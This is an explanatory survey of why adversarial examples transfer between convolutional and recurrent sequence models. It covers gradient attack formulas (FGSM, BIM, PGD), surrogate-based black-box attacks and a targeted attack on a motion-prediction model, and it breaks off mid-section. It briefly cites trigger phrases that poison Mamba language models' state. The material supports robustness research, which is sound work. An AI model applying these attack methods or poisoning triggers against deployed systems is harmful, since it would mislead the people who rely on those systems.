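# Transfer of adversarial examples between convolutional and recurrent sequence models

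## Transfer attacks and the two kinds of sequence model

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer or one the attacker has chosen. The best-known examples are photographs with added noise too faint for a person to notice. Models that process sequences, such as sound recordings, sensor readings, sentences or share prices, can be fooled in the same way, and a sequence changed like this is called an adversarial sequence.

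These inputs are a security concern mainly because they transfer. An attacker who cannot look inside a model can build an adversarial sequence on their own model, called the source model or surrogate, and then send it to the model they want to attack, called the target model. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial sequences made on the source that also succeed on the target.

Convolutional and recurrent networks are two widely used kinds of sequence model. A convolutional network slides a set of learned filters along the input, while a recurrent network processes it step by step and carries a running state. Despite this difference, adversarial examples made for one kind often work against the other, sometimes much better in one direction than in the other. It is hard to establish whether architecture causes this asymmetry.

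The first experiment showed that the measured difference in transfer between two networks can depend on the size of the distortion. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Two of them, A and B, had different layer sizes but learned from the same 30,000 images. For each network, they searched for the smallest distortions that would fool it, then tested the distorted images on the other. Images made on A fooled B 26.2% of the time, while images made on B fooled A only 6.25% of the time, which looks like a fourfold advantage for A as a source. When they enlarged the same distortions from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the two rates rose to 98% and 96%. The gap nearly disappeared, though rates so close to 100% leave little room for one.

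Network C shared A's design but none of its training images. A's enlarged distortions fooled C 43% of the time and B 98% of the time, so in this comparison sharing data mattered more than sharing a design. There was only one network of each kind, so luck in training could account for some of the difference.

### Making an adversarial sequence

Start with the white-box case, where the attacker can see the model's parameters. Every network has a loss J(x, y), a number that grows as the prediction for input x moves away from the correct label y. Training follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. An attack takes the gradient with respect to the input instead: for each value in the sequence, how fast would the loss rise if that value went up a little? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line attack,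 the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so nearly every value moves up or down by exactly ε. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any one value. These small changes can have a large effect because they add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, they shift the output by ε·m·n. With 1,000 inputs, an average magnitude of 0.1 and a budget of 0.01, the output shifts by 1.

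One large step can overshoot, since the gradient changes along the way. The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced, takes many steps of a smaller size α, recomputes the gradient each time and clips the result back into the budget:

x₀ = x,  xₖ₊₁ = clip( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y)) ), where clip keeps every value within ε of the original

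Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used a version that starts from a random point inside the budget and can restart from many others. They ran 100,000 restarts on each of several images and found that the final losses were very close together. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better, which makes PGD a reasonable measure of how badly a network can fail.

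None of this depends on the input being an image. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) adapted FGSM and BIM to a series of T real numbers with little change to the formulas. These formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack seeks one particular output by taking steps that reduce the loss for that output. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that the two kinds of attack are the same when there are only two classes.

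### A sliding filter and a carried state

A convolutional layer applies the same short list of weights, called a filter, at every position in a sequence. For example, if the readings are 1, 0, 2, 1 and the filter weights the previous reading by −1 and the current one by 1, the outputs are 1, −1, 2, −1, counting the missing reading before the start as 0. Each output is the change from the previous reading. A real layer has many filters and passes their results through a non-linear function, but each output still depends on a fixed span of readings.

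A gated recurrent unit (GRU) keeps a state h and updates it at each step t. With a single unit the equations are:

rₜ = σ(w₁xₜ + u₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁)

zₜ = σ(w₂xₜ + u₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂)

gₜ = tanh(w₃xₜ + u₃rₜhₜ₋₁ + b₃)

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜgₜ

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, which lets r and z work as gates. The reset gate r sets how much of the old state goes into the proposed new value g, and the update gate z sets how much of g replaces the old state. For a simple example, let w₂ = w₃ = u₃ = 1 and b₂ = −1, with everything else 0 and a starting state of 0. The table shows the results of running the same four readings through both layers, first unchanged and then with the first reading raised from 1 to 1.1.

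| Step | Reading | Filter output | Filter output after the change | GRU state | GRU state after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (then 1.1) | 1 | 1.1 | 0.381 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −1.1 | 0.329 | 0.363 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.801 | 0.810 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.843 | 0.848 |

The change affects only two steps of the filter's output. In the GRU it affects every later state, but the effect shrinks from 0.039 at the first step to 0.005 at the last. Most of the decrease happens at step 3, where the large reading opens the update gate and the layer overwrites much of its previous state. How long an early change persists in a GRU therefore depends on the inputs that follow it.

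Stacking convolutional layers widens the span of input that each output depends on. The network that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked has nine such layers, with filters of length 8, 5 and 3 repeated three times, so each output of the ninth layer depends on 40 consecutive readings. The network then averages those outputs over the whole series before choosing a class, so even an early reading can affect the result. A temporal convolutional network (TCN) is a convolutional network whose filters cover only present and past inputs. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is an older recurrent model related to the GRU, with a separate memory cell.

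In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) showed that the loop in a recurrent network does little to hinder gradient attacks, whose outputs they called "adversarial sequences". They unfolded the loop into a chain with one copy of the unit per time step, then computed gradients with the ordinary chain rule. FGSM then applies unchanged if the inputs are continuous numbers. Words are not, so for text they used the gradient to pick replacement words from a dictionary. Changing about 9 words in 71 made an LSTM that sorted film reviews into positive and negative misclassify all 2,000 reviews. Some of the replacements were crude (one opened a complaint about a film with "Excellent"), and the reviews came from the training set, where the LSTM had been 100% accurate, against 78% on new reviews. The attack was also purely white-box,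 and they left black-box attacks on recurrent networks to future work.

### Three experiments under one name

Researchers call an attack black-box when the attacker cannot see the target model's parameters and gradients. The term covers at least three kinds of experiment, and only one is much use for comparing architectures.

Direct querying needs no surrogate. The attacker sends the target a series of altered inputs, using each output to choose the next one. Some methods estimate the gradient from small changes in the output scores, and others try random alterations and keep the ones that help. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, describes both approaches, along with hybrids that combine queries with a surrogate.

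A query-trained surrogate is one such hybrid. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) began with a small set of inputs (for example, ten images of each digit), had the target label them, and trained a substitute network on the results. They then shifted the inputs in the directions that most affected the substitute's output, had the target label the new inputs, and repeated the cycle. An image classifier they had trained through MetaMind, an online service, misclassified 84.24% of the examples made this way. With logistic regression, a simple linear model, as the substitute, the figures were 96.19% for a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google. Rosenberg and colleagues' 2018 attack on malware detectors also used a query-trained surrogate, though the cyber security survey lists it only under transferability.

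In a pure transfer attack, the attacker sees none of the target's outputs. They collect their own data, train a surrogate on it, build an adversarial sequence against the surrogate and send that sequence to the target. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, regard this as the most realistic setting. It is also the least reliable one for the attacker, who "relies somewhat on luck", according to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field.

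Only pure transfer tests whether independently trained networks share weaknesses. A query-trained surrogate learns its decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label flips, from the target's outputs, so an adversarial sequence may carry over just because the surrogate is a decent copy. Papernot and colleagues' black-box study suggests this, since the substitutes' gradients correlated with the target's, and the type, number and size of the substitute's layers had relatively little effect on the attack's success. A convolutional surrogate trained on an LSTM's labels is partly a copy of that LSTM, so a high transfer rate between the two shows that the copying worked, but not whether the attack would have transferred if each had learned the task separately. Direct querying has no source model, so it can't test for shared weaknesses.

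### What a fair comparison needs

Interpreting a transfer rate between architectures requires a same-architecture baseline. Suppose that 55% of the adversarial sequences made on a convolutional network also fool an LSTM. If sequences made on a second LSTM, identical except for its random starting weights, fool the first one 58% of the time, then switching architecture barely reduces transfer, whereas a baseline of 95% would mean a large reduction. The baseline can be well below 100%. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained five digit classifiers of each of several kinds on separate sets of 10,000 images. The transfer rate was above 94% between logistic regression models but fell as low as 49% between deep networks of the same design, though an unknown part of that loss came from the different training data.

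Some targets also fail without an attack. Szegedy and colleagues tested a linear classifier that performed poorly because they had regularised it so heavily. It misclassified 21.1% of the adversarial images made on a two-layer network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the clean images, so the first figure is not evidence of transfer. A simple way to separate transfer from ordinary error is to count only the inputs that the target classified correctly beforehand, and to use random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation as a baseline. Szegedy and colleagues' networks A, B and C had error rates under 3% on images with random noise, so the transfer to those networks was real.

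A study also needs at least several training seeds of each kind of model, because two networks of the same design can end up with different weaknesses if their random starting weights differ. A difference between one convolutional network and one LSTM may therefore come from the starting weights rather than the design. Even in image classification, where models are plentiful, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) complained in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* that researchers had considered too few source and target models. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) re-tested 12 attack methods on 18 models from four families of network. The ranking of the methods changed, and transfer was weaker than tests among convolutional networks alone had suggested.

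Then there is the target's own fragility, which is the easiest thing to mistake for a strong source. When Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow crossed different kinds of model, the decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the adversarial examples, depending on the source, and the deep network between 0.82% and 38.27%. The ranges do not overlap. Any source at all looked good against the tree. (The tree's own record as a source is hard to read, because the attack on it made changes only about a tenth as large as the others.)

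Normalised transfer corrects for this by dividing the damage a transferred sequence does to the target by the damage a white-box attack does to the same target. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues give figures for an ordinary network and one they had hardened by adversarial training, which means including attacked inputs in its training. The last column shows the ratios calculated from these figures.

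| Source → target | Error, transferred examples | Error, white-box FGSM on the target | Normalised transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened → ordinary | 40.9% | 89.4% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary → hardened | 19.6% | 17.9% | 1.09 |

Dividing each transfer error rate by the target's error rate under white-box FGSM reverses the ranking of the two sources. The hardened network's examples produce twice the raw error rate, but their target is a network that FGSM can fool nine times out of ten. The ratio of 1.09 means that transferred examples did slightly more harm to the hardened network than FGSM did with full access to its gradients, so FGSM cannot have been close to the strongest attack on that network. A weak white-box attack in the denominator inflates the ratio, and PGD with several restarts is a safer choice.

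Demontis and colleagues' analysis explains why such a correction is necessary. How much harm a transferred attack can do depends partly on the size of the target's input gradients and partly on how closely they align with the surrogate's. The size of those gradients depends only on the target.

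## Why a perturbation made on one architecture can work on the other

Two networks can work very differently inside and still react alike to a small change in the input. If the change is small enough, its effect on the target depends only on the target's input gradient. Write d for the perturbation and g_T for the target's gradient. To a first approximation, the target's loss changes by

d · g_T

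The dot product multiplies the two lists value by value and adds the results. The formula is the same for convolutional and recurrent targets.

Demontis and colleagues derived what this implies for an attack of fixed Euclidean length ε, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On the source, whose gradient is g_S, the most damaging perturbation of that length points straight along g_S. Sending the same perturbation to the target gives:

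damage from the transferred attack ≈ ε · ‖g_T‖ · cos θ

damage from a white-box attack ≈ ε · ‖g_T‖

Here ‖g_T‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. Dividing the first line by the second shows that normalised transfer for this kind of attack is cos θ, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The angle between two gradients doesn't depend on their order, so when transfer is much stronger in one direction, gradient alignment alone can't explain the difference.

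### A recurrence that is also a filter

Consider the simplest possible recurrent layer, which halves its old state and adds the new reading:

hₜ = 0.5hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

Substituting the formula into itself repeatedly gives hₜ = xₜ + 0.5xₜ₋₁ + 0.25xₜ₋₂ + 0.125xₜ₋₃ + …, which is a convolution whose filter weights halve with each step back in time. The four most recent readings give nearly the same output, because all the older ones together change it by at most 0.125 if readings lie between −1 and 1. The layer is linear, so the gradient of its output with respect to the readings is its weights, and a rise in the output can serve as a simple measure of the damage a perturbation does.

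The table compares this recurrence with two convolutional filters. A white-box attack of length 0.1 raises the recurrence's output by 0.115.

| Filter, latest reading first | Cosine with the recurrence | Rise in the recurrence's output, attack of length 0.1 made on the filter | Sign attack, recurrence → filter | Sign attack, filter → recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0) | 0.99 | 0.114 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
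| (0.3, −0.6, 0.9, 0) | 0.17 | 0.020 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

An attack made on the first filter harms the recurrence almost as much as a white-box attack does, while an attack made on the second does about a sixth as much harm. Both filters are convolutional, so the difference comes from their final weights.

The last two columns show normalised transfer for FGSM. Its budget applies to each value rather than to the overall length, so the ratio becomes

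sign(g_S) · g_T / ‖g_T‖₁

where ‖g_T‖₁ adds up the absolute sizes of the target's slopes. Only the signs of the source's gradient count, but the target's slopes count in full, so swapping the two models changes the result. With the first filter, all the recurrence's signs are right for the filter. In the other direction the filter ignores the fourth reading, so the attack leaves that reading alone and gives up 7% of the possible damage. The gap is small here, but it can become very large on a long series.

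### What can make transfer one-sided

The transfer rate counts only perturbations that carry the input across the target's decision boundary. If that boundary is roughly flat and lies at distance r from the input, a transferred attack of length ε succeeds when ε · cos θ is greater than r, where θ is the angle between the attack and the shortest path to the boundary. Suppose cos θ is 0.5 in both directions of transfer and the attack has length 1, so that it succeeds on inputs less than 0.5 from the target's boundary. If 80% of the test inputs lie that close to one network's boundary and only 20% lie that close to the other's, the transfer rates will be 80% and 20%, even though the alignment is the same in both directions.

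Curvature can also make transfer one-sided. The first-order formula assumes that the slope at the original input stays constant, but real slopes change as the input moves, and they may change faster in one network than in the other. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) restates an upper bound on transfer that Yang and colleagues proved in 2021. The bound depends on the size of the gradients, their similarity and a cap on how fast they can change, which is multiplied by ε². It holds only for small ε. It also assumes the same caps for both models, which rules out two of the most likely causes of one-sided transfer.

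*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) gives a different bound, which limits the loss on the target to the sum of the loss on the source, a term for how flat the source's loss is around the adversarial example, and the largest gap between the two models' losses nearby. Any effect of architecture would be in that gap, which an attacker can't calculate without access to the target. *DRIFT* (2025) uses the first-order relation for defence by training a set of input filters so that their gradients disagree. Its theorem limits the expected transfer between filters to a multiple of the perturbation budget, the gradient size and the average agreement between gradients.

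Finally, the attack on the source model may be poor. Demontis and colleagues distinguish attacks that stop as soon as the source misclassifies the input from attacks that use the whole perturbation budget to make the source as confident as possible in a wrong answer. The second kind transfers better because a sequence that barely crosses the source's decision boundary may well not cross the target's. Comparisons of two sources should therefore report how well the attack worked on each.

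The first-order account can't explain a normalised transfer above 1, such as the 1.09 for Goodfellow and colleagues' hardened network, because a cosine can't exceed 1.

### Evidence from simpler classifiers

Demontis and colleagues tested this account on classifiers that distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on a different 5,900, never queried the target, and repeated the experiment ten times. The models were support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, small fully connected networks and random forests, each in a simple and a complex version.

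Within each type of model that the researchers could attack directly, the simple version had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. Simple models also made better surrogates on average, even with only 20% of the surrogate training data. The researchers attributed this to the stability of the loss surface. When they retrained a complex model on a different sample of images, its loss at a given point varied more than a simple model's did, so an attack was more likely to exploit a quirk of that one model. The cosine between gradients also correlated with the ratio of transferred to white-box error, as the derivation predicts. The main findings held in a second test, in which the attacker added up to 30 features to malicious Android apps.

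The fragility of the random forests depended on the kind of change the attacker could make. On the digits, attacks made on most other models fooled them with small perturbations. These attacks changed almost every pixel, so they were likely to change a sensitive one on every path through a tree. For example, one tree split on whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On the Android apps, the attack could change only a few of the 5,000 features, and the forests were much more robust.

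None of the models in these tests was convolutional or recurrent. Demontis and colleagues also warn that gradient sizes are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. Their complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. Likewise, an LSTM with larger input gradients than a TCN is not necessarily more fragile, because its outputs may also be further from the decision boundary.

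The advantage of smooth surrogates seems to extend to deep networks. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) reports that extra training to align source models flattened their loss surfaces and reduced their gradients, and that attacks made on these models transferred better.

### When the two families compute the same thing

Why should the gradients of a convolutional and a recurrent network line up at all? One possible reason is that the networks compute nearly the same function. Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Recurrent, Convolutional, and Continuous-time Models with Linear State-Space Layers*, designed a layer for which the two forms are exactly equivalent. It carries a state x forward and computes an output y from an input u:

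xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + Buₜ

yₜ = Cxₜ + Duₜ

With A, B, C and D fixed, unrolling the first line gives a convolution with the filter (CB, CAB, CA²B, …), plus the direct term Duₜ. A program can run the layer one step at a time or apply the whole filter at once. Both methods give the same outputs and input gradients, so an adversarial sequence made on one version works equally well on the other, apart from rounding errors.

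This exact equivalence doesn't carry over to a GRU or an LSTM, because their gates depend on the input. Gu and colleagues prove that a gated update of the form

xₜ = (1 − σ(z))xₜ₋₁ + σ(z)uₜ

amounts to simulating a simple decay process with a time step of eᶻ. A wide-open gate corresponds to a long time step. When z depends on the input, every sequence in effect gets its own filter. An attack on a gated network can change that filter as well as the signal passing through it, whereas the filters in a convolutional layer stay fixed after training.

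Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, showed how close to a feed-forward network a non-linear recurrent network can come. They call a recurrent model stable if every update shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a factor λ < 1, whatever the input. Such a model forgets, so a copy that sees only the latest k inputs can stand in for it. The two states differ by at most a tolerance τ if

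k ≥ log( LB / ((1 − λ)τ) ) / log(1/λ)

where L limits how strongly the state responds to an input and B limits the size of the inputs. With L = B = 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, a model with λ = 0.5 needs a window of 8 readings. With λ = 0.99 it needs 917.

Their main theorem extends this to training. If the full and truncated models start from the same weights and learn by gradient descent with step sizes that shrink as 1/t, their final predictions also differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, and the window needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of training steps. The theorem also requires bounded inputs and smooth functions.

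Ordinary LSTMs don't meet the stability condition. Forcing them to meet it did not hurt performance on a music task, but on a word-prediction task it raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 95.7 to 113.2. Miller and Hardt also found that their ordinary LSTM language models behaved stably on real text when they measured the shrinkage over 80 to 100 steps at a time. This gives some support to the comparison with convolution, but an attacker's inputs aren't ordinary text and might push a model out of the stable range. *Feed-forward approximations to dynamic recurrent network architectures* (2017) also notes that feed-forward approximations are inaccurate when the recurrent dynamics are unstable or oscillate.

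The theorem doesn't establish that adversarial examples transfer between the two architectures, for two reasons. First, the truncated model is the same recurrent unit run over a short window, and Miller and Hardt leave open whether an ordinary convolutional network could take its place during training. Second, gradient attacks depend on a model's gradients, and two models with close outputs can have very different gradients. For example, adding 0.01 · sin(1000x) to a function changes its output by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by 10.

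Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, considered two networks that compute exactly the same function but whose internal representations differ by a linear transformation. Any attack on the input transfers perfectly. If the attacker perturbs an internal representation instead, transfer depends on how the two representations are aligned. When they differ by a random rotation in H dimensions, the transferred effect averages about √(2/(πH)) of its original size, or 3.5% for H = 512, and is as likely to help the target network as to harm it.

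They also trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Pixel attacks made on one classifier worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Attacks on internal layers mostly failed to transfer, with occasional exceptions at the first layer. In language models, attacks that inserted 80 learned vectors before the text worked on the original model but almost never on others of the same width. These experiments don't compare convolution with recurrence, but they matter for tests on sequences because, if the attacker changes a word's learned embedding instead of the word itself, poor transfer may be due to mismatched embeddings rather than architecture.

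The result also complicates a proposal by Cox and Bunzel (2025) in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*. They suggest choosing test surrogates by centred kernel alignment, a score for how similar two networks' internal representations are, and including both high and low scorers, but they ran no experiments of their own. A low score needn't mean weak transfer, since networks with different representations can compute the same function. When researchers have access to both models, the cosine between their input gradients is a more direct measure.

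### Fragile patterns in the shared data

Separately trained networks may rely on the same patterns in the data, which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes as an explanation for transfer. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if an attacker can destroy that correlation with a small perturbation. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so networks learn useful features whether or not they are robust. An attack on a non-robust feature can therefore also fool other networks that use it.

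"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) tested whether perturbations contain useful patterns. Its main experiment altered each training image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the image with that wrong class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled. New classifiers were trained on it and tested on normal images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their accuracy was 63.3% when the wrong classes were picked at random and 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label, even though the visible content then pointed consistently to the wrong answer. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that help classify real images.

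To link this to transfer, they made such a dataset with ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from the dataset. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only five architectures and some other similarity to ResNet-50 could explain both results.

Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and from which a new network can't learn to classify normal images, so shared features can't account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that such features are one cause. Gabriel Goh pointed out that some robust information leaks into the randomly relabelled dataset and produces a small amount of test accuracy. This objection applies less to the other dataset, where robust features should lower the score. Goh also showed that the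 formal definition admits artificial features, built from a robust feature and a useless one. Ilyas and colleagues reply that classifiers trained on such features wouldn't have done well on normal images.

The shared-feature account predicts that transfer depends on how the networks were trained, and newer work on images supports this. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. Adversarial examples made on adversarially trained networks fooled the other architecture more often than examples made on ordinary networks did, in both directions. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that adversarially trained classifiers were sensitive in similar regions of the input even when their architectures differed, and that examples made with plain PGD transferred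 between them about as well as examples made with a method designed for transfer.

In the second result, similarity between ordinary classifiers was close to zero and transfer between them was weak. This part of the result fits poorly with the shared-feature account of Ilyas and colleagues, which was meant to explain transfer between ordinary networks. Architecture also affects transfer. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) found that 2,336 perturbed images that fooled one ResNet, a type of convolutional network, fooled other ResNets much more often than they fooled networks of other designs.

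### What separates the two families

The clearest difference is how far back in time the gradient reaches. In the simple recurrence above, the slope halves with each step into the past. In any stable recurrent network, the influence of an early reading on the last state shrinks at least as fast as λᵏ. This is the vanishing gradient problem. Miller and Hardt measured it in language models by tracking how much the loss at a later step depended on an earlier input. The gradient decayed over moderate distances in both plain recurrent networks and LSTMs, though more slowly in LSTMs.

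A gradient concentrated on recent readings does not by itself make a recurrent network a weak source for attacks of fixed Euclidean length, because the cosine between the two networks' gradients is the same in both directions. It can make the network a weak source for sign attacks. Suppose a series has 100 readings. A recurrent network predicts from its last state, with a gradient that halves at each step back, while a convolutional network averages over the series and weights every reading equally. The signs of their gradients agree on the latest five readings and on about half of the other 95. Those five readings account for most of the recurrent network's gradient but only a twentieth of the convolutional network's, so a sign attack transfers less well from the recurrent network to the convolutional one than in the other direction.

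An FGSM attack made on the convolutional network then has the right sign on the five readings that carry 97% of the recurrent network's total slope, so normalised transfer is about 0.97. In the reverse direction, the attack gains on five readings and the effects of the other 95 roughly cancel, so transfer is only about 0.05. Under a Euclidean attack, normalised transfer equals the cosine between the two gradients, which is about 0.17 in both directions. Vanishing gradients thus produce a nearly twentyfold gap under FGSM and no gap under a Euclidean attack. This case is constructed, but the same effect could explain the one-sided transfer between a TCN and DeepGRU, a recurrent model, in experiments on human movement. Repeating a sign-based test with a Euclidean attack would be a simple way to check.

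On long series, the gradient for early readings can disappear completely. A gradient that halves at every step rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic after about 150 steps, and FGSM doesn't change a reading whose gradient is zero.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) offer a different explanation in *TSFool*. They say gradient attacks perform poorly on recurrent time-series classifiers because the loop prevents direct differentiation. This is wrong in principle, since Papernot and colleagues had already unfolded the loop and applied the chain rule. Wang and colleagues acknowledge unfolding but consider it slow and hard to scale to long series. Those objections are fair, but they don't explain why an attack that does compute the full gradient should transfer badly.

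Recurrent sources aren't always weak. *ARB4WM* (2026) tested attacks between agents of the Dreamer family, which control simulated robots using a recurrent model of their surroundings. On one task, perturbations made on the Dreamer-InfoNCE variant averaged 0.76 to 0.77 on a measure of lost performance, compared with 0.55 to 0.56 for perturbations made on Dreamer itself. The measure doesn't divide by white-box damage, and it counts any shortfall from a perfect score as a loss, even without an attack. Still, the result shows how much sources can differ within one recurrent family.

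A saturated gate can keep a gradient attack from finding a weakness. The slope of the gate function σ is at most 0.25, and it falls to 0.0066 when the gate's input is 5. A small change to that input then hardly moves the gate, so the gradient gives the attacker little information about what would happen if the gate closed. A perturbation made on a different network doesn't rely on that gradient and may close the gate anyway, so a transferred attack can beat a white-box one. Saturation can also help the attacker, because a gate saturated so that it preserves the old state lets the gradient pass back through many steps.

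Convolutional networks have a sharper limit on how far back a reading can affect the prediction. If a TCN predicts from its last output and that output covers 40 readings, the gradient for the 41st reading back is exactly zero. Attacks made on the TCN therefore leave that reading unchanged, and any change to it from an attack made on an LSTM has no effect on the TCN.

Average pooling over the whole series, as in Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' network, removes this limit, though each position then contributes only a small share of the result. Max pooling keeps only the largest value of each feature, so the gradient flows back through a single position per feature. Both LSTMs and TCNs can either average over positions or use only the last output. A study that compares a convolutional network that pools with an LSTM that predicts from its last state therefore changes both the architecture and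 how outputs are combined across positions, and the second difference may matter more.

### State-space models as a test case

State-space models could help separate these effects because they share features with both families. The best known is Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced as a language model. Its recurrence is mostly linear, but the input controls the step size and some of the weights, so it has no single fixed filter. Like a gated network, it can lose what it has stored. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) reports that a short trigger phrase can irreversibly overwrite part of Mamba's state, and that similar phrases strengthened attacks on a model combining Mamba with a transformer.

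Most of the transfer tests use images. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) tested transfer in both directions between transformers and Vision Mamba, which keeps the overall layout of a vision transformer but replaces the transformer blocks with Mamba blocks. Transfer was strongest with DeiT, a version of the vision transformer, at every model size, and next strongest with the standard version. Models with the same layout shared weaknesses even though their central component differed, which fits the view that the rest of the design matters too. However, the comparison included no older recurrent networks.

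*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) tests its attack on state-space models as well as convolutional networks and transformers. The attack queries the source model but doesn't need its gradients, and its images transferred to all three families more reliably than those from comparable query-based attacks. Poor gradients in the source model would hinder this kind of attack less than one that relies on them.

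Studies disagree about how fragile state-space models are as targets. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (2024) cites an earlier finding that VMamba, another image model based on Mamba, is easier to attack than convolutional networks. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) found that VMamba and a related model were more robust to its standard attacks than two transformers and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. When the perturbation was restricted to high frequencies, meaning fine detail, the standard vision transformer was the most robust. A perturbation made on a source that responds mainly to fine detail could therefore look strong on one target and weak on another for reasons unrelated to how well the attacker optimised it.

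## Predicting human reactions from body movement

The evidence for one-sided transfer between a TCN and DeepGRU comes from a single experiment. In *Adversarial Interaction Attack*, Koren, Ke and colleagues (2021) trained both networks to predict how one person will react to another's movements, then attacked each network and tested the adversarial sequences on the other. At the larger budgets, sequences made on the TCN fooled DeepGRU more than 80% of the time for almost every target reaction, while sequences made on DeepGRU fooled the TCN only about 30% of the time. Koren, Ma and colleagues also presented the work as a poster, *Adversarial Interaction Attacks*, at an ICML workshop.

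### The task and the two networks

Each frame of the input is a skeleton, meaning a list of positions for a person's joints. One person is the actor and the other the reactor. At frame t the network has seen the actor's skeletons up to that point and predicts the reactor's:

f(x₁, …, xₜ) = yₜ

The network outputs a sequence of joint positions with no class label, so the attacker must first decide what counts as a wrong prediction. Koren and colleagues used targeted attacks, each aimed at one chosen reaction. In one example, the actor offers a handshake and the network predicts a punch, which would be dangerous if a robot used the prediction to decide how to move.

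The recordings come from the SBU Kinect Interaction Dataset, made with a cheap depth camera. *Two-person Interaction Detection Using Body-Pose Features and Multiple Instance Learning* (Yun, Honorio and colleagues, 2012) introduced the dataset. Seven people in 21 pairings acted out eight interactions: approaching, departing, pushing, kicking, punching, hugging, shaking hands and exchanging objects. The dataset has about 300 recordings at 15 frames a second, with 15 joints tracked per person. The tracking is noisy, especially when two bodies overlap, and some interactions are hard to tell apart. For example, people extend and withdraw their arms in much the same way to shake hands and to exchange an object.

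Because they had so little data, Koren and colleagues used every recording twice, swapping the actor and reactor the second time. They kept four of the 21 pairings for testing, or roughly 57 recordings (114 sequences after the swap). This test set is large enough to show that a 50-percentage-point gap is real for these two networks, but not that another TCN and DeepGRU would have the same gap.

The convolutional network follows a design that *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2018) proposed as a replacement for recurrent networks. Its filters skip over frames, and the skip doubles with each layer, so the span of input behind each output grows exponentially with depth. The version in this experiment has ten hidden layers of 256 units. If it kept the doubling, even filters of length 2 would cover 1,024 frames,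 more than a minute of movement. A limited span is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

DeepGRU (Maghoumi and LaViola, 2018) is a gesture recogniser that passes its input through five stacked GRU layers, then uses an attention module to pick out the most informative frames before choosing a class. Koren and colleagues replaced the attention module and classifier with a linear layer that outputs joint positions. They trained both networks for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) but did not match their sizes, and they do not report either network's prediction error on unaltered sequences.

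### The attack and its loss

The attack uses PGD to reduce a loss with two terms:

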